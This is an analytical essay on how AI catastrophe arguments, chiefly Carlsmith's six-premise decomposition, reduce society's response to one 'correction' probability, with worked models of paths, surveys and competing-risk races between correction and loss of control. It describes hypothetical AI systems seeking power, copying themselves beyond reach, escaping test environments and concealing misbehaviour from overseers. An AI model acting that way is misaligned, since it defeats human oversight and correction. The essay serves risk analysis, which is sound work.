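# Society's response as a single probability in AI catastrophe arguments

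## How AI catastrophe arguments are split into premises

No artificial intelligence (AI) system has ever taken control away from humanity, so there are no past cases to count, and any probability for that event has to come from argument. A common method is to list the premises that would all have to be true for the catastrophe to happen, put a probability on each, and multiply. An argument of this form is called a decomposition. It lets two people who disagree about the total find the premises they disagree about.

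The premises in an AI catastrophe argument usually include one covering everything people might do once AI systems begin to misbehave. Companies could withdraw a product, engineers could find and repair the fault, and governments could ban a whole class of systems, and any of this could happen early or far too late. Arguments that assign a probability to each premise often reduce all these possibilities to one percentage. Whether one percentage can represent them all, and whether it makes the risk look too high or too low, depends on what kind of number it is, which takes a little probability theory to explain.

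### Conditional probability and the chain rule

A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another is true. Suppose a traveller's first flight is late 20% of the time, and she misses her connection on half of those days. The chance that both happen is 0.20 × 0.50, or 10%. If she also misses 2.5% of her connections when the first flight is on time, she misses 12% overall. Multiplying the 20% by this 12% would give 2.4%, about a quarter of the correct figure, because the 12% also includes days when the first flight is on time.

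The chain rule extends this to as many steps as one likes. With a vertical bar for "given", three steps look like this:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The rule is exact even when the steps depend on one another, because the conditional probabilities account for any dependence. The only difficulty is in estimating those probabilities. At each step, the person making the estimate has to imagine a world in which every earlier step has already come true, and give the probability for that world rather than for the world as it is now.

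The steps also need separate evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, trace chains that run from a first failure to a permanent catastrophe, and they insist that each link needs its own empirical or theoretical argument. A demonstration that AI systems can cause serious damage, for example, is no demonstration that nobody could stop the damage from spreading. (They decline to put a number on extinction at all.)

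### Carlsmith's six premises

The main example here is the decomposition in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation. He considers only catastrophes in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have.

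His wording relies on two abbreviations, APS and PS. APS stands for advanced capability, agentic planning, and strategic awareness. An APS system beats the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans using a model of the world, and that model is good enough to represent what gaining power would do for it. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, plans in this sense but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game. PS stands for power-seeking. A system is practically PS-aligned if, in the situations it would actually meet in use, problems with its objectives would never lead it to seek power in unintended ways. It is PS-misaligned if they would.

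By 2070, then:

1. "It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems." Carlsmith gives this 65%.
2. "There will be strong incentives to build APS systems." 80%.
3. "It will be much harder to develop APS systems" that are "practically PS-aligned" in use than to develop ones that are "practically PS-misaligned" (whether or not the decision-makers know it) "but which are at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway". 40%.
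4. "Some deployed APS systems will be exposed to inputs where they seek power" in ways that are "misaligned and high-impact", which he gauges at more than $1 trillion of damage in total. 65%.
5. "Some of this misaligned power-seeking will scale (in aggregate)" until it reaches "the point of permanently disempowering ~all of humanity". 40%.
6. "This will constitute an existential catastrophe." 95%.

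Every percentage after the first is conditional on all the lines above it. Multiplying down the list gives:

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

These numbers give a 13.5% chance of the trillion-dollar failures, and in 60% of those cases the failures stop short of disempowerment. The final estimate is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

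He asks readers not to put too much weight on these numbers, and the range of results supports that caution. Multiplying his low-end values for the six premises gave about 1%, while his high-end values gave about 40%. He also treats the result as a lower bound, since a power-seeking system could cause a catastrophe without every premise holding. For example, someone might release a dangerous system by accident, even if nobody found it attractive to deploy. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

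How the premises are grouped is also a choice. In an appendix, Carlsmith compresses the argument into three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. The 20% covers the high-impact failures, the disempowerment and the judgement that it is catastrophic, so society's response no longer has its own premise. The three original probabilities for those steps multiply to 24.7%. Similarly, the original second and third premises multiply to 32%, compared with 35% in the shorter version. Both gaps are small, but they are a reminder that these probabilities are judgements and that a person may judge a combined premise differently from its parts.

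An argument of this form can produce a high or low probability, depending on the numbers assigned to its premises. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares assigned the same three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%.

### Correction, warning shots, takeoff and hazard rates

The fifth premise, the correction premise of this decomposition, is the most important one for the rest of this report. It amounts to the claim that correction fails on a scale that matters. Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean that people notice an AI system seeking power in unintended ways and prevent it from gaining or keeping that power. His easy example is a laboratory that sees a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. Correcting a system that has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world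 would be much harder. After a long discussion of what might help or hinder correction, Carlsmith puts the probability of failed correction, "the single number" for short, at 40%.

A warning shot is a visible failure of a comparatively weak system, one that people can still correct and that gives evidence of danger from stronger systems. For example, if developers catch an AI agent trying to break out of a contained test environment, they lose very little and learn something about the methods they used to build it. This evidence also applies to the next, more capable agent because they may build it with the same methods.

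Takeoff is the transition from some given level of frontier AI capability to a much higher and riskier one. Suppose the lower level is a system that can do the work of a competent programmer and the higher level is one that outperforms whole research institutes. A six-month takeoff between them leaves far less time to study the first failures than a fifteen-year one. Carlsmith separates speed from other properties that are often given the same name. For instance, very fast progress could still continue earlier trends, and it might not leave one company or country far ahead of the others.

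The last term is the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard is 1% a month, the chance of getting through one month without the event is 0.99, and the chance of getting through twelve is 0.99^12, or about 0.886. The chance that the event happens within the year is therefore about 11%. This is slightly less than 12% because each month's 1% applies only if the event has not already happened. Some models of takeoff use a hazard rate instead of a single percentage for the whole period.

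Small risks compound over time, so it is easy to reach a drastic conclusion from a yearly estimate that seems modest. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example in his reply to a review of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone considers each of the next hundred years in turn, knows nothing in particular about 2093, and decides that a 99% chance of surviving that year sounds reasonable. Applied to every year, that guess implies a 63% chance of extinction within the century. The multiplication is correct, but nobody has thought about whether the 99% is.

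### The fifth number is an average

The traveller's overall rate of missed connections, 12%, is a weighted average of her rates on late and punctual days. She misses 50% on the late days, which are a fifth of all days, and 2.5% on the punctual ones, so her overall rate is 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.025 = 0.12. By the law of total probability, the chance of any event can be calculated this way, as the average of its chances in separate cases, weighted by the probability of each case, as long as the cases don't overlap and together cover every possibility.

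Each case for the correction premise is a path, meaning one complete way events could unfold, with its own speed of AI progress, incidents and responses to them. Only one path will happen, so paths cannot overlap, and their probabilities can be added without counting any catastrophe twice. Adding the probabilities of AI risks sorted by mechanism would count some catastrophes twice because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, those categories overlap. For example, competition between developers can weaken safeguards against every kind of failure, and deliberate misuse may involve autonomous systems.

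Write E for the state of affairs in which the first four premises are all true. The fifth number is then

P(correction fails | E) = the sum, over all paths, of P(path | E) × P(correction fails | path and E)

An invented example shows how a 40% probability of failure could arise. Suppose that, given E, progress is gradual with probability 75% and rapid with probability 25%. Correction fails 25% of the time on the gradual paths and 85% of the time on the rapid ones. The overall probability of failure is then 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.1875 + 0.2125 = 0.40. This is an average over all the paths, and no path in the example has a 40% chance of failure.

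Published formulas sometimes have such an average in plain view. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the probability of doom, by which it means human extinction or permanent disempowerment, as

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over. p₃ and p₄ cover the ways in which an AI that has taken over can fail to be both well aligned and corrigible (open to correction). The sum adds two separate routes to the same outcome, each a product of conditional probabilities. Factoring out p₁p₂ gives p₁p₂ × [p₃ + (1 − p₃)p₄]. The bracket is a weighted average of 1 and p₄, with weights p₃ and 1 − p₃. Replacing it with a single percentage of the same value would not change the total.

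The same holds for Carlsmith's 40%. If the weights and failure probabilities are right, their average is the correct probability for the fifth premise, and a model that followed every path separately would arrive at the same 5.1%. Collapsing society's response into one number therefore introduces no error unless someone estimates the number for the wrong set of paths, computes it from one typical path, or keeps using it after conditions have changed.

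### How the number goes wrong

The weights on the paths are easy to get wrong because they must be conditional on the earlier premises, which may be more likely on some paths than on others. In the invented example, suppose that gradual progress has a probability of 90% and rapid progress 10% before conditioning on any premises, and that the first four premises are three times as likely to all come true if progress is rapid. Conditioning on those premises changes the weights to 75% and 25%. Averaging with the original weights gives a 31% probability of failed correction instead of the correct 40%, which lowers the final estimate from 5.1% to about 4%. Carlsmith lists this error among the known hazards of his method, since people may find it hard to imagine really updating on the earlier premises.

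His own figures show how much the probability of disempowerment depends on which premises one assumes. Given all four earlier premises, it is 40%. Given only the first three, it is 0.65 × 0.40, or 26%, assuming that AI systems could not disempower humanity without first causing a trillion dollars of damage. A reader who pictures a dangerous system newly released, but not the trillion dollars of damage, is estimating the second probability. Overlooking the damage can also push the estimate up, because the reader might forget that the world would be thoroughly alarmed after that much damage, and so underrate its chances of responding.

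Another mistake is to estimate the chance that correction fails from the most likely path alone, which can happen even when one has considered the right set of paths. In the example, the most likely path is gradual progress, with a failure rate of 25%, and using that rate would lower the final estimate to about 3%. This leaves out the rapid paths, which are a minority but account for more than half of all failures (0.2125 of the 0.40). If the rapid paths had been the more likely ones, the same mistake would have made the estimate too high. Assuming an average speed of progress does not fix this, because the chance of failure at the average speed need not equal the average of the chances at the various speeds.

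An estimate of the probability that correction fails also depends on when and for what purpose someone made it. It reflects what they knew at the time. If several years of evidence raised the weight on gradual progress from 75% to 95%, and nothing else changed, the 40% in the example should fall to 28%. New laws or a stronger generation of systems could also change the failure rate along each path. A number copied from a 2021 report doesn't reflect any of these changes unless someone recalculates it.

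Changing the date in the question can have the same effect, and not always in the obvious direction. Carlsmith notes that moving his deadline beyond 2070 would raise his total, because there would be more time for everything on the list to happen. Soares would give humanity much better odds if artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most mental work) arrived only after 2070. The two answers are compatible because a later deadline adds scenarios to those already counted, whereas a later arrival rules out the early scenarios, including those in which people had the least time to prepare.

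## Where published arguments put society's response, and what number they give it

Carlsmith gives his fifth premise a probability of 40% after a chapter on how people might respond when AI systems already in use begin to seek power. The chapter contains almost no numbers. It describes a process in which failures change what people know and do, which then changes the conditions for later failures. Only his overall judgement of how this process would turn out enters the multiplication. Other writers have divided society's response differently, and people who accept his division have given the same premise very different probabilities.

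### What Carlsmith describes in words

Weaker systems are easier to correct. They are also worse at predicting when people will catch them, so Carlsmith expects some early attempts at unintended power-seeking to happen where people can stop them. He would prefer these warning shots to come early, because researchers and the wider world would then have more time to understand them and address the cause. If highly capable systems follow soon afterwards, there may be little time to act on the evidence, although some decisions, such as recalling a product, can be made quickly.

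Warning shots can also stop while the danger remains. A more capable system can better model what its overseers are looking for and foresee which attempts would fail. Carlsmith therefore expects fewer visible failures from stronger systems whether or not anyone has made them safer, and people could mistake the decline for success. Gradual progress doesn't guarantee a long series of warnings either. A system may need about as much understanding to see why power is useful as to avoid getting caught, in which case it might misbehave openly only for a short period, or not at all.

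People may also see a warning and fail to fix the problem. Developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they would detect. Some companies or governments may carry on because they think the risk is low, or because they will accept it for profit or power. Carlsmith compares this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, the issue reached the highest levels of government in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet the problem was still getting worse when he wrote. He admits that harm from AI could be more immediate and easier to trace to its cause, which should make a response easier.

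Larger failures could provoke larger responses. Carlsmith imagines AI systems stealing money, seizing infrastructure or manipulating people on a large scale, but humans still containing them. Companies might then recall products, legislators might pass new laws, and governments might ban whole classes of automated systems, which would have seemed out of the question before the incident. As precedents, he notes that nuclear accidents contributed to a large reduction in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and that people have refrained from human cloning mainly for ethical reasons. Defences would also improve, since people could use other AI systems to detect and resist the dangerous ones. He expects the conditions under which people build and use AI to "adjust dynamically" to the problems they have seen so far, especially if progress is gradual.

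This adjustment could fail in several ways. Very rapid progress would leave little time for it and disrupt society in general. If safe methods cost much more than risky ones, careful developers would be at a disadvantage, including those trying to use safe AI against unsafe AI. Some systems might behave well long after their release and seek power only once other failures had weakened society. Carlsmith concludes that these scenarios are hard to analyse in any detail because they involve so many actors, factors and feedback loops.

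Carlsmith also considers outcomes between full correction and total defeat. People might be unable to remove a system that had made enough copies of itself, or they might decide that removing it would be too disruptive, for example if it meant shutting down the internet. They might then confine the system to some area of activity and share power with it. Carlsmith thinks this situation would already be dire, and he wonders how stable it would be. In his calculation, it counts as avoiding catastrophe unless nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power by 2070.

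### The reasons behind the 40%

Carlsmith explains his number for the fifth premise in three sentences. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and very far from the disempowerment of all humanity, so he doesn't think one inevitably leads to the other, especially if takeoff is slow. But he thinks a world that has suffered this much damage from power-seeking AI is in serious trouble, and that it might recover but this is far from certain. For comparison, he cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. The fifth premise therefore starts from a major disaster, but one that cost much less than a disaster countries have recently survived.

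His caveats apply to this number as much as to the others. His overall estimate of the risk moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He also had general doubts about the whole argument, because specific visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong and because the people he talked to most about AI risk were mostly already concerned about it. He tried to adjust his probabilities roughly for such doubts, so the 40% may include a correction for his own possible bias as well as his judgement about society, and other people cannot tell how much each contributed.

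Readers also can't recover how the 40% depends on the speed of takeoff. Carlsmith indicates that he is more hopeful if takeoff is slow, but he gives no separate figures. One person might reach 40% as in the earlier invented example, with a 25% chance of rapid progress. Another might reach it with a 50% chance of rapid progress and failure rates of 60% if progress is rapid and 20% if it is gradual. If both then learned that rapid progress was 75% likely, the first should move to 70% and the second to 50%. A reader who knows only the 40% can't tell which revision to make.

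### Society responds before the fifth premise too

Society starts responding before the damage reaches a trillion dollars. Carlsmith begins his chapter on deployment (moving an AI system out of testing and into a position of real influence) by observing that people adjust their use of a technology to its safety. If nobody could build aircraft that reliably stayed in the air, people would mostly stop flying. Failures are also expensive for the company responsible. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Someone deciding whether to release a doubtful AI system would have similar reasons for caution, and earlier failures would affect how dangerous they thought it was.

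There is also pressure in the other direction. A developer may release a system because a competitor is about to, and the more developers there are, the more likely one of them is to be careless. The systems people most want to use may also be the dangerous ones, because useful systems are hard to leave alone.

These considerations already affect the third premise, which says that safe systems will be much harder to develop than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy. Carlsmith gives this premise only a 40% probability, partly because of public backlash, regulation, liability and the threat of personal harm to decision-makers. He also expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release. Society's response also affects the fourth premise, on high-impact failures. Carlsmith expects a good number of warning shots before any such failure, so the premise can be true only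 if people respond to them inadequately. This is one of his main reasons for giving the premise a 35% chance of being false.

Carlsmith's 20.8% chance that the first three premises are all true divides into 7.3 percentage points in which the failures never cause a trillion dollars of damage, 8.1 points in which they do but stop short of disempowerment, and 5.4 points in which humanity loses power. So when the first three premises are true and humanity still keeps power, nearly half of the probability comes from failures too small for the fifth premise to apply. Some of those failures stay small for reasons unrelated to society's response, since the systems may be too limited to do more damage. The third premise also includes some of society's response, but he doesn't estimate how much.

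The fifth number therefore covers only late correction, in worlds where early correction wasn't enough, so it can rise even when society gets better at responding. Suppose 100 worlds suffer a trillion dollars of damage, and 40 of them go on to disempowerment. If governments took warning shots more seriously, they might prevent the damage in 50 of the worlds that would have recovered anyway. Of the 50 worlds still damaged, 40 would end in disempowerment. The fifth number would double from 40% to 80%, the fourth would halve from 65% to 32.5%, and the total risk would stay the same.

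A real improvement in government would probably prevent some of the 40 disasters too. But the probability of the fifth premise alone is a poor measure of how well society copes with dangerous AI, so anyone who becomes more hopeful about regulation after reading Carlsmith's report has to reconsider the third and fourth premises as well as the fifth.

### Four survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, divide the problem according to how humanity might survive. Their argument for catastrophe has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and they identify four main ways this could happen:

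- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans research that would make them extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals prevent them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable systems that have the goal of destroying humanity.

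Society's response mostly falls under the cultural plateau, where AI is banned, and oversight. A ban would need worldwide agreement, even though each country or company has an interest in the benefits of advanced AI. Oversight doesn't require anyone to give up those benefits, but it has to become more reliable as the systems become more powerful, and there are limits to how reliable people can make it. A person could easily be hopeful about one and not the other. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that those who put their hopes in a ban should prepare to use AI accidents to win support for it.

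They describe the four stories as layers in a Swiss cheese model of accident prevention. Every layer has holes, but humanity survives as long as one of them works. The probability of destruction is then another product:

P(doom) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban | no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails | neither plateau) × P(oversight fails | the other three have failed)

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use this structure to make rough estimates of P(doom). They argue that ruling out any significant risk would take unreasonable confidence in the survival stories. To use invented numbers, if each of the four layers has a 10% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.9^4, or about 66%. At 50% each, it falls to about 6%. To bring it down to 1%, each layer would need about a 68% chance of working. Since 68% isn't extreme for any one layer,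 the argument has to rest on the particular obstacles to each story.

It also matters whether the layers fail for the same reasons. Rivalry between countries could both prevent a ban and lead them to spend less on oversight. Oversight would then be more likely to fail in a world without a ban than in general, so the final factor in the product should be higher.

Their estimates can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's total because the estimates are for different events. Carlsmith's covers the period up to 2070, whereas theirs cover a few thousand years. They count extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not AI systems merely having political control. The longer period makes oversight much harder to rely on. With a constant 0.1% chance of failure each year, an oversight system would have about a 95% chance of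 failing at least once in 3,000 years.

### A fault tree with containment as one condition

An older model includes even less of society's response in the corresponding step. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) uses a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to analyse accidents in systems such as nuclear power plants. The catastrophe is at the top, and each layer below it shows the events and conditions that would combine to cause the layer above. In the paper's scenario, people build a "seed" AI that can improve itself. It becomes, or produces, an AI far more intelligent than humans, with enough of an advantage to dominate the world.

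Two layers below the catastrophe are six conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Superintelligence is possible by this route.
2. Someone creates the seed AI.
3. Containment fails.
4. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
5. The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

Barrett and Baum treat each of these conditions as either true or false. They assign no probabilities because they consider many of the quantities too uncertain.

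The third condition is closest to Carlsmith's correction premise. Containment could mean preventing the AI from starting or continuing to improve itself, building restrictions into it, using other AIs to restrain it, or enhancing human abilities so people can keep up. In a footnote, Barrett and Baum acknowledge that the rest of society could take containment measures too, but they don't model these as interventions. They do include review boards that could redirect or forbid risky research, which would help mainly by preventing someone from building a dangerous seed AI.

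A ban passed in response to an accident therefore has no obvious place in the containment step. That omission may not matter much if a seed AI becomes superintelligent within days, since nobody would have time to pass a ban. But if weaker systems fail visibly for several years first, the model leaves out most of what Carlsmith means by corrective feedback.

### How much the fifth number changes the total

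Carlsmith's other five probabilities multiply to 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.95, or about 0.128, so his total is 0.128 times the probability of the fifth premise. Setting that probability at 5% gives a total of about 0.6%, and setting it at 95% gives about 12%. Even if correction were certain to fail, the total would be 12.8%. Anyone with a much higher total must also disagree with Carlsmith about at least one other premise.

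Moving the alignment premise from 5% to 95% would also multiply the total by nineteen, but people who have thought about the fifth premise, disempowerment, do give answers this far apart. In a later exercise on Carlsmith's premises, superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions) gave it 5%. Soares gave 95% to a combined premise covering high-impact failures, disempowerment and catastrophe, which implies at least 95% for each of the three, because a product of probabilities can't be larger than any of its factors.

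Other estimates fall in between. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay entered in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker, Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. Fourteen described themselves as at least marginally expert. The average estimate for disempowerment was 57.0% overall and 75.9% among these self-described experts. The table puts each estimate into Carlsmith's chain and leaves his other numbers unchanged.

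| Who gave the estimate | Fifth premise | Resulting total |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 5% | 0.6% |
| Carlsmith | 40% | 5.1% |
| All respondents in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* | 57.0% | 7.3% |
| Self-described experts in the same survey | 75.9% | 9.7% |
| Soares (implied) | at least 95% | at least 12.2% |

These people weren't all answering quite the same question. Bates's survey had no 2070 deadline and excluded cases in which someone deliberately gives an AI a catastrophic task. Its question was also about a system with the power to cause a lot of damage, whereas Carlsmith's fifth premise assumes that AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars in damage. These differences in wording may explain some of the spread in the table.

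The survey suggests that the chance of stopping a dangerous AI is an important source of disagreement, though less important than Bates claims. Multiplying the average answers gives an overall risk of 18.7% for the full sample and 29.6% for the experts, and *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* attributes almost all of this gap to disempowerment. Putting the experts' 75.9% for disempowerment into the full sample's chain raises the overall risk from 18.7% to 24.9%, a little over half of the gap. Most of the rest comes from the experts' lower estimate of deliberate misuse, which raises the probability that AI gets out of control by itself.

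### Can this number separate low-risk worlds from high-risk ones?

Bates's main result comes from a simulation based on the survey. The method is from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no signs of alien civilisations when some estimates suggest there should be many. Each run of the simulation picks a respondent's answer at random for each premise separately, then multiplies the answers together. In about half of the 5,000 runs, the risk of catastrophe was below 3%, while in around 5% of them it was 50% or more.

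*'Dissolving' AI Risk* then compares the answers that went into runs with a risk below 3% and runs with a risk above 35%. The two premises that best separated the groups were whether someone would deliberately give an AI a catastrophic task and whether a power-seeking AI would go on to disempower humanity. Bates considers the second more useful, since a deliberate attack would kill most people anyway. On this analysis, if the chance of containing such an AI is 60% or better, we very likely live in a low-risk world. However, one version of the essay names containment as the best separator in its analysis but the difficulty of alignment in its summary.

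A "world" in this simulation is a random combination of people's opinions. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors:

log(total) = log(p₁) + log(p₂) + ... + log(p₆)

When the answers are drawn independently, the variance of the total is the sum of the variances of the terms on the right. A premise therefore does a lot to separate low totals from high ones if respondents disagree widely about it, especially if some of their answers are very low. If they all give the same answer, the premise does nothing to separate the totals, even if that answer is wrong. The result is good evidence that these 42 people's disagreement about containment matters to their conclusions, but much weaker evidence that containment decides the actual risk.

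Drawing the answers independently also separates answers that came from the same person. Suppose half the respondents are optimists who give 20% to both alignment difficulty and disempowerment, and the other half are pessimists who give 80% to both. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 4% for the optimists and 64% for the pessimists, an average of 34%. If the simulation mixes their answers at random, half the runs combine an optimist's answer with a pessimist's and give 16%. The average falls to 25%, even though the respondents' answers are the same. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* acknowledges that its method is very sensitive to correlation between a person's answers.

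A separate problem is that the essay's headline risk estimate, 1.6%, is a geometric mean, which gives very low values much more influence than an ordinary average does. If two equally likely worlds had risks of 0.1% and 40%, the overall chance of catastrophe would be about 20%, but the geometric mean of the odds, converted back into a probability, would be about 2.5%. The ordinary average is the right measure of the overall chance, and for Bates's runs it is several times higher than 1.6%. The distribution of results may still help someone decide what to investigate next, which is the purpose Bates emphasises.

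Bates also points out that the model assumes there is only one AI to contain. If containing the first dangerous system doesn't ensure that people will contain the next, a single probability of containment can be badly misleading. For example, if the chance of containing each of three systems is 60% and the outcomes are independent, the chance of containing all three is about 22%.

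## Timing: correction as a race against loss of control

A 60% chance of containing a dangerous system leaves open how long containment takes and how long people have to manage it. Comparing those two lengths of time gives another way to state the correction premise. The window is the time from the first serious failure until correction is no longer possible, for instance because the system has copied itself to more places than anyone can find. Correction fails if it takes longer than the window:

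P(correction fails) = P(time correction takes > window)

An estimate of whether society will correct the problem in time depends on which failure it starts from. Carlsmith's 40% is conditional on a trillion dollars of damage, so his fifth premise covers only the time left after that. Someone who starts from the first warning shot is considering a longer period, and so is estimating a different probability.

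### The race with two constant rates

In the simplest version, correction has a constant hazard rate c and irreversible loss of control has a constant hazard rate d, so the average wait for either one alone is one divided by its rate. With c at 1/20 per month, correction would take 20 months on average if control could never be lost.

Consider a single hour of the race. The chance of correction in that hour is proportional to c, the chance of loss is proportional to d, and the chance of both is negligible. If the race ends in that hour, it therefore ends in loss with probability d/(c + d). The rates never change, so this is true of every hour, and it must also be true of the race as a whole:

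P(correction fails) = d/(c + d)

For the probability that loss comes first to equal 40%, correction has to be 1.5 times as fast as loss (c = 1.5d). With d = 1, the formula gives 1/(1.5 + 1) = 0.40. If d doubles and c stays the same, the result is 2/(1.5 + 2), or about 57%. The probability doesn't double to 80% because correction still comes first in many cases.

The chance of failure depends only on the ratio of the two rates. It is 40% whether correction takes 20 months on average and loss of control takes 30, or they take 20 days and 30 days. So we can't tell from the 40% alone whether governments would have years to act or less than a month. The risk also wouldn't change if AI sped up both processes equally.

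### Adding a response lag

Some parts of a response may not speed up. People have to notice the failure, find its cause, agree on what to do and then do it. The response lag, L, is the shortest time these steps can take. Society can lose control of AI during the lag, but it can't correct the failure until the lag ends.

Success now requires two things. Control has to survive the lag, which has probability e^(−dL). This is the same compounding as multiplying 0.99 by itself for each month of a 1% risk, but with the months cut into ever smaller pieces. After the lag the original race begins, and correction wins it with probability c/(c + d). Multiplying the two gives the chance of success, so the chance of failure is

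P(correction fails) = 1 − e^(−dL) × c/(c + d)

Suppose c is 1/20 a month, d is 1/30 a month and the lag is 12 months. Then dL is 12/30, or 0.4, and e^(−0.4) is about 0.67. In about a third of cases, control is lost before any adequate response could take effect. In the rest, correction comes first 60% of the time, so the chance of success is 0.67 × 0.60, or about 0.40. The lag raises the chance of failure from 40% to 60%.

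If d also doubles, to 1/15 a month, control lasts through the lag in only 45% of cases, and correction comes before loss of control in 43% of those. Correction then succeeds in 19% of all cases, so the probability of failure rises to 81%.

| Rates | Failure with no lag | Failure with a 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| c = 1/20, d = 1/30 a month | 40% | 60% |
| Loss twice as fast | 57% | 81% |
| Correction twice as fast once the lag is over | 25% | 50% |
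| Both twice as fast | 40% | 73% |

The last row shows why the pace of AI progress matters even if AI helps defenders as much as it helps dangerous systems. Doubling both rates doesn't change the chance of failure when there is no lag, but with a 12-month lag it raises that chance from 60% to 73%, because failure is more likely to happen before the response begins. Faster correction after the lag has limited value, since failure would still have a probability of 33% even if correction were instant from month 12. Halving the lag to six months would reduce the original 60% to 51%, almost as large a reduction as doubling the rate of correction would achieve.

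A lag makes failure more likely even if the average time to correction stays the same. Suppose correction still takes 20 months on average, but now consists of an unavoidable 12-month lag followed by a random wait averaging 8 months. The probability of failure rises from 40% to 47%, because correction can no longer happen in the first year.

These results assume that control is as easy to lose on the first day as in the second year. A system might instead need time to gather money, computers and influence. Carlsmith notes that manufacturing more computing hardware could be slow and expensive, and that some scientific work requires laboratories and physical experiments. If loss of control were impossible for the first 12 months, a 12-month lag would not add to the risk, and the chance of failure would return to 40%. The effect of a lag therefore depends on how much of it overlaps with the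 period when control could be lost.

### Competing risks

Medical statisticians call this kind of race competing risks. A cancer patient may die because the disease returns or because of the treatment, and whichever happens first rules out the other. *Competing risks and the clinical community* describes this as a starting state and two absorbing states, which nobody leaves, each with its own hazard rate. In the AI case, the starting state is a serious failure that nobody has corrected yet, and the two hazards are c and d.

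A common mistake in medicine is to estimate one risk as though competing risks didn't exist. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research*, which uses dialysis patients as its example, warns that the result describes an ideal world with only one type of event. At the rates above, with no lag, the chance of losing control within 24 months would be 55% if nobody could correct the failure, and the chance of correcting it in that time would be 70% if control could never be lost. These can't both be the actual chances of each outcome, because they add up to 125%.

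The quantity that belongs in a forecast is the cumulative incidence. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* defines it as the probability that the event of interest happens by a given time and the competing event does not happen by then. For loss of control by time t, it is

d/(c + d) × (1 − e^(−(c + d)t))

The first part is the chance that people lose control before they correct the failure, and the second is the chance that one or the other has happened by time t. At 24 months, there is a 35% chance that people have lost control and a 52% chance that they have corrected the failure. In the remaining 13% or so of cases, neither has happened. Carlsmith's question ends in 2070, so a case still unresolved then counts as a catastrophe avoided. His 40% therefore doesn't imply a 60% chance that people will have fixed the problem by then.

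Studying only the incidents that end well also makes society's response look much faster than it is. In this example, correction would take 20 months on average if people always had time to finish. When correction wins the race, it takes only 12 months on average, because slower attempts usually lose.

Estimating the two times separately has a deeper problem. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* explains that if a patient dies from a recurrence of the disease, nobody can observe when the treatment would have killed them. Researchers can't estimate the distribution of each time from such data unless they assume that the two times are independent, and they can't use the data to test that assumption. Similarly, if engineers shut down a dangerous AI system after three months, they don't find out whether they would have lost control of it one month later or three years later.

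The formulas above all assume that the window and the correction time are independent, and dropping that assumption can change the probability of failure a lot. Suppose the window is equally likely to be 12 or 36 months, and correction is equally likely to take 6 or 24. Correction fails only if it takes 24 months and the window is 12. If the times are independent, that happens 25% of the time. If slow corrections always come with short windows, it happens 50% of the time, and if they always come with long windows, it never happens.

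Carlsmith expects rapid progress to cause general upheaval, which could slow society's response when there is little time for correction. But a fast, frightening failure could also make governments act sooner than they would in a slow decline. The slowdown seems the greater concern if takeoff is very fast, because even a frightened government has to work through the institutions that the upheaval is disrupting.

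### Why an average window gives the wrong answer

If a forecaster is unsure how long the window will be, using its average length can make the risk look too low or too high. Suppose correction takes 12 months plus a random delay that also averages 12 months and has a constant hazard rate. Failure is then certain if the window is 12 months or less, and for a longer window of w months its probability is e^(−(w − 12)/12).

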